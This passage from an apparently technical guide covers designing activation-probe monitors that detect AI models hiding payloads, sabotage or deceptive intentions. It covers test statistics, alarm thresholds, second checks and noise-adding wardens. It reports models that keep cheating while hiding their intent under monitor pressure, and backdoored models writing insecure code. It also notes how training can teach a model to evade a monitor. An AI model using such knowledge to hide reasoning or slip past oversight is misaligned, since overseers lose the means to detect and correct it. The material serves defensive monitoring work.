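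| What the model read | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Conclusion with another problem's premises | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

Much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe's AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This gap is much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

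They tested the probe on logical structures that were absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a structure. For a sabotage monitor, the equivalent is to train on some kinds of program and test on others. Shuffling the labels is another control. If the probe still appears to work, it is memorising its examples or benefiting from a leak between training and test data.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example of a strong signal that measures the wrong thing. When they compared right answers with no answer, instead of with wrong answers, the resulting direction mostly detected that an answer was present. It was more consistent across questions but much worse at choosing the right answer.

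Villuri and colleagues use output scores and probe results together to diagnose whether information is hidden. If both are accurate, the information is not hidden from someone who can read the output scores. If only the probe is accurate, the output conceals the information. If neither is accurate, they conclude that a linear probe has no further verdict to find. A payload encoded in the product of two signs would also give that last result, so monitor designers should try a quadratic probe too before concluding that nothing is there.

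### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a monitor catches the payload in all 300 test transcripts. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the designers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. With n tests and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

The tests must be independent. If the 300 transcripts are ten small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the monitor always succeeds or fails on a whole scenario, there are only 30 independent tests and the limit is about 10%.

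The limit also applies only to cases like those tested. Three hundred successes with a payload stored along one direction give no assurance that the monitor will work on a payload stored in a product, or with a new language, a new persona or a longer transcript.

The same calculation works for false alarms. Alfano and colleagues tested a text monitor that flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Using a slightly more cautious formula, they give an upper limit of 0.12% on its false alarm rate, which would still allow 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million harmless transcripts without an alarm.

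### Count the alarms before setting the threshold

If ten transcripts in a million contain serious misbehaviour, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. At ten minutes each, checking every alarm would take about 168 hours.

A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

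| False alarm rate | False alarms | Bad transcripts caught, of ten | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 5.4 | 35% |

The same monitor would be far more useful on the open models that Goodfire tested. If half of all transcripts contain cheating, about 99.9% of alarms at the 0.1% setting are genuine. Designers therefore need to estimate how common the behaviour is. They can do this by having people check a random sample, unless the behaviour is too rare to appear in it.

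The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Raising the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 0.1 percentage points therefore counted as much as missing another 1% of one type of attack. False alarms are more acceptable from a monitor that alerts a reviewer than from one that interrupts the user.

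A threshold may flag a different share of harmless traffic once the monitor is in use. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, and it flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. When they lowered the limit to 1%, the monitor flagged 2% of harmless security questions from an outside test. This is cover mismatch, and an operator can measure it by running the monitor on real traffic before letting it trigger any action.

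### What a second check changes

A developer can run a slower, more accurate check on just the transcripts that the probe flags. If this check confirms 90% of genuine alarms and 1% of false ones, about 18 of the 1,009 alarms remain, and eight of those are genuine. The system then catches 81% of the bad transcripts instead of 90%, and the second check runs on only 0.1% of the traffic.

The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but the second check may also be more likely to misclassify transcripts that the probe gets wrong. If the second check confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 200 would remain, and only 4% of the confirmed alarms would be genuine.

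Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Cases below the lower threshold pass, cases above the upper one trigger an alarm, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using either Flash or the probe alone, although the uncertainty was large.

A second check that reads only the text could defeat the purpose of the activation monitor when the payload is hidden. If the transcript looks innocent and all the evidence is in the activations, a text reviewer would dismiss genuine alarms as readily as false ones. In the example above, it would confirm only 1% of the nine genuine alarms, so the system would catch almost nothing.

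The second check therefore needs another source of evidence. It could rerun the task from the flagged point in a sandbox to see what the model does, repeat the task with standardised wording, or question an activation oracle. It could also examine the consequences of the agent's actions, for instance by testing the program it wrote. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response.

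### Match the design to the payload

The options below suit different payloads. The one-bit intention and the 32-bit access code are those of the running case.

| Option | One-bit intention | 32-bit access code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several layers and types of probe | Useful | Useful | More false alarms, or stricter thresholds |
| Evidence combined per user or task | Useful if the bit recurs | Useful if the code is spread out | Storage and delay |
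| Follow-up questions | Useful | Limited | Extra computation at each step |
| Fixed wording in tests | Little use | Useful | Covers only a narrow range of prompts |
| Monitor kept out of training | Necessary | Necessary | A lost training signal |
| Monitor held in reserve | Useful | Useful | Some detection given up |
| Coarser or noisier activations | Almost no use | Some use | Possible loss of capability |

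**Several layers and types of probe.** On Kimi K3, the largest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, an ensemble of linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 for hidden side tasks. Probes that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. The team cites work suggesting that a model may represent different kinds of deception in different ways or along many directions at once. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that the directions for correct answers to three kinds of question were nearly perpendicular in two of their models. A single probe for "deception" may therefore miss some kinds of deception.

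Where a probe reads can matter as much as its type. In *GAVEL* (2026), reading attention outputs instead of MLP hidden states cut the false alarm rate on harmless data from 20.4% to 1.0%.

If any one of ten probes can trigger an alarm, their false alarms can add up. A designer can keep the total at 0.1% by setting each probe's false alarm rate to 0.01%, but each probe will then miss more. Adding probes that nearly always agree with one another therefore reduces detection, because they catch little that the others miss.

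**An operator can combine evidence per user or task**, counting weak alarms instead of acting on each one. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of innocent sessions, and the operator investigates any user with at least five flags in 50 sessions. If flags are independent, the operator would investigate about one innocent user in 7,000, but 57% of users whose sessions each have a 10% chance of a flag.

False positives are not independent in practice. A security engineer may trigger a cyber monitor every day, so the operator should compare users with others who do similar work. For a model's own misbehaviour, combining evidence by task or model version makes more sense than combining it by user. Combining evidence does little to help detect a decision that appears at one token in one transcript.

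The monitor can add a follow-up question to a copy of the conversation and read the activations at the reply. The question can prompt the model to represent a hidden decision in a form that a probe can read. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early version that compared activations after "yes" and "no" replies to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The resulting direction almost perfectly separated prompts on which a deliberately tampered-with model would write insecure code from other prompts.

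Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the reply to a question and subtracted one probe score from the other, which cancels any bias that the context adds to both scores. On longer tasks, general questions caused false alarms, so they needed a more specific one. The choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in their smallest Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

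*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends combining a prompt with a probe when enough computation is available, because the combination needs less training data and generalises well. However, the question in the prompt has to concern what the monitor is meant to detect. Asking a model whether it is doing anything harmful may not lead it to bring up an access code.

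The slack theorems imply that template prompts, which have fixed wording, test well for the access code but poorly for the intention. They are also impractical for most live traffic, because users choose their own words.

**A monitor kept out of training.** *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that agents became more capable and better behaved when they were mildly rewarded for satisfying a monitor of their written reasoning. When the pressure was too strong, they kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning. The paper suggests accepting some loss of performance to keep the reasoning readable. Training against an activation monitor also risks teaching a model to hide its intentions, and training can change activations more directly than written reasoning.

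A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest alarms is also indirectly selecting for versions that the monitor can't read, as well as for versions that behave well. One choice among ten conveys at most 3.3 bits about the monitor, far less than thousands of training steps would, but repeated choices add up. It is safer to use alarms to find and fix the tasks that encourage cheating, as Goodfire proposes, and then retrain without the monitor's scores.

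The designers can build a second monitor from different examples, layers and measurements, and reserve it for occasional audits. If alarms from the main monitor fall after a round of training but those from the reserve monitor don't, the model may have learned to evade the main one. If both fall, better behaviour is more likely, though not certain. Each decision based on the reserve monitor makes it less independent, so the designers shouldn't use it for routine choices between model versions.

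### Disturb the payload instead of detecting it

An active warden alters the activations to damage any payload they contain. After the monitor reads each activation, the owner could round it or add random noise before the next layer uses it.

The square root estimate predicts that adding noise or rounding does little to limit a faint payload spread over the whole activation. If the later layers can't predict the ordinary variation, adding noise a tenth as large as that variation raises the total noise power by 1% and reduces the limit in the running case from 413 bits to 409. Rounding each number to the nearest half standard deviation reduces it to about 405. Halving the limit would require added noise as large as the ordinary variation.

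Adding noise works better against later layers that can predict the ordinary variation. If they could predict 99% of it and the warden could predict none, the limit without added noise would be about 41,300 bits. The small amount of noise in the first example would halve that limit.

The one-bit intention is much harder to disrupt. When the model spreads the bit over the whole transcript, as in the earlier example, noise as large as the activations' ordinary variation would probably make the model useless, but it would only raise the later layers' error rate from about one in 740 to one in 59.

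How badly the noise harms the model depends on which directions it affects. The LEACE experiment showed that a model can depend heavily on a few directions and hardly at all on others. So if a payload lies in directions that the model needs for ordinary work, the owner can't disturb it without harming that work too.

An owner who wants to try adding noise should test it on the models with planted payloads. They can raise the noise in small steps and measure how often the payload survives and how well an ordinary copy of the model does its usual tasks. If the model's performance falls before the payload is destroyed, noise is unsuitable.

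### Retest after every update

Fine-tuning a model can make an existing monitor less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. Compressing a model's weights harmed monitor performance less than fine-tuning the compressed model did.

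The damage depended on what the update was for. Fine-tuning for safety left a probe for refusals fairly stable, while fine-tuning for privacy did the most harm to probes for private information. An update that targets the behaviour a monitor detects is therefore a particular reason to retest that monitor.

Not every update causes this problem. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, retraining the probe after the model's training made no meaningful difference. An operator can check for it by running the old probe and a retrained one on the same labelled texts. If only the retrained probe works, the operator should replace the old one and set a new threshold. If neither works, the behaviour may have disappeared, or the model may now encode it in a way that this type of probe can't detect. The operator should check whether the model still misbehaves on the test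 tasks before concluding that the behaviour has disappeared.
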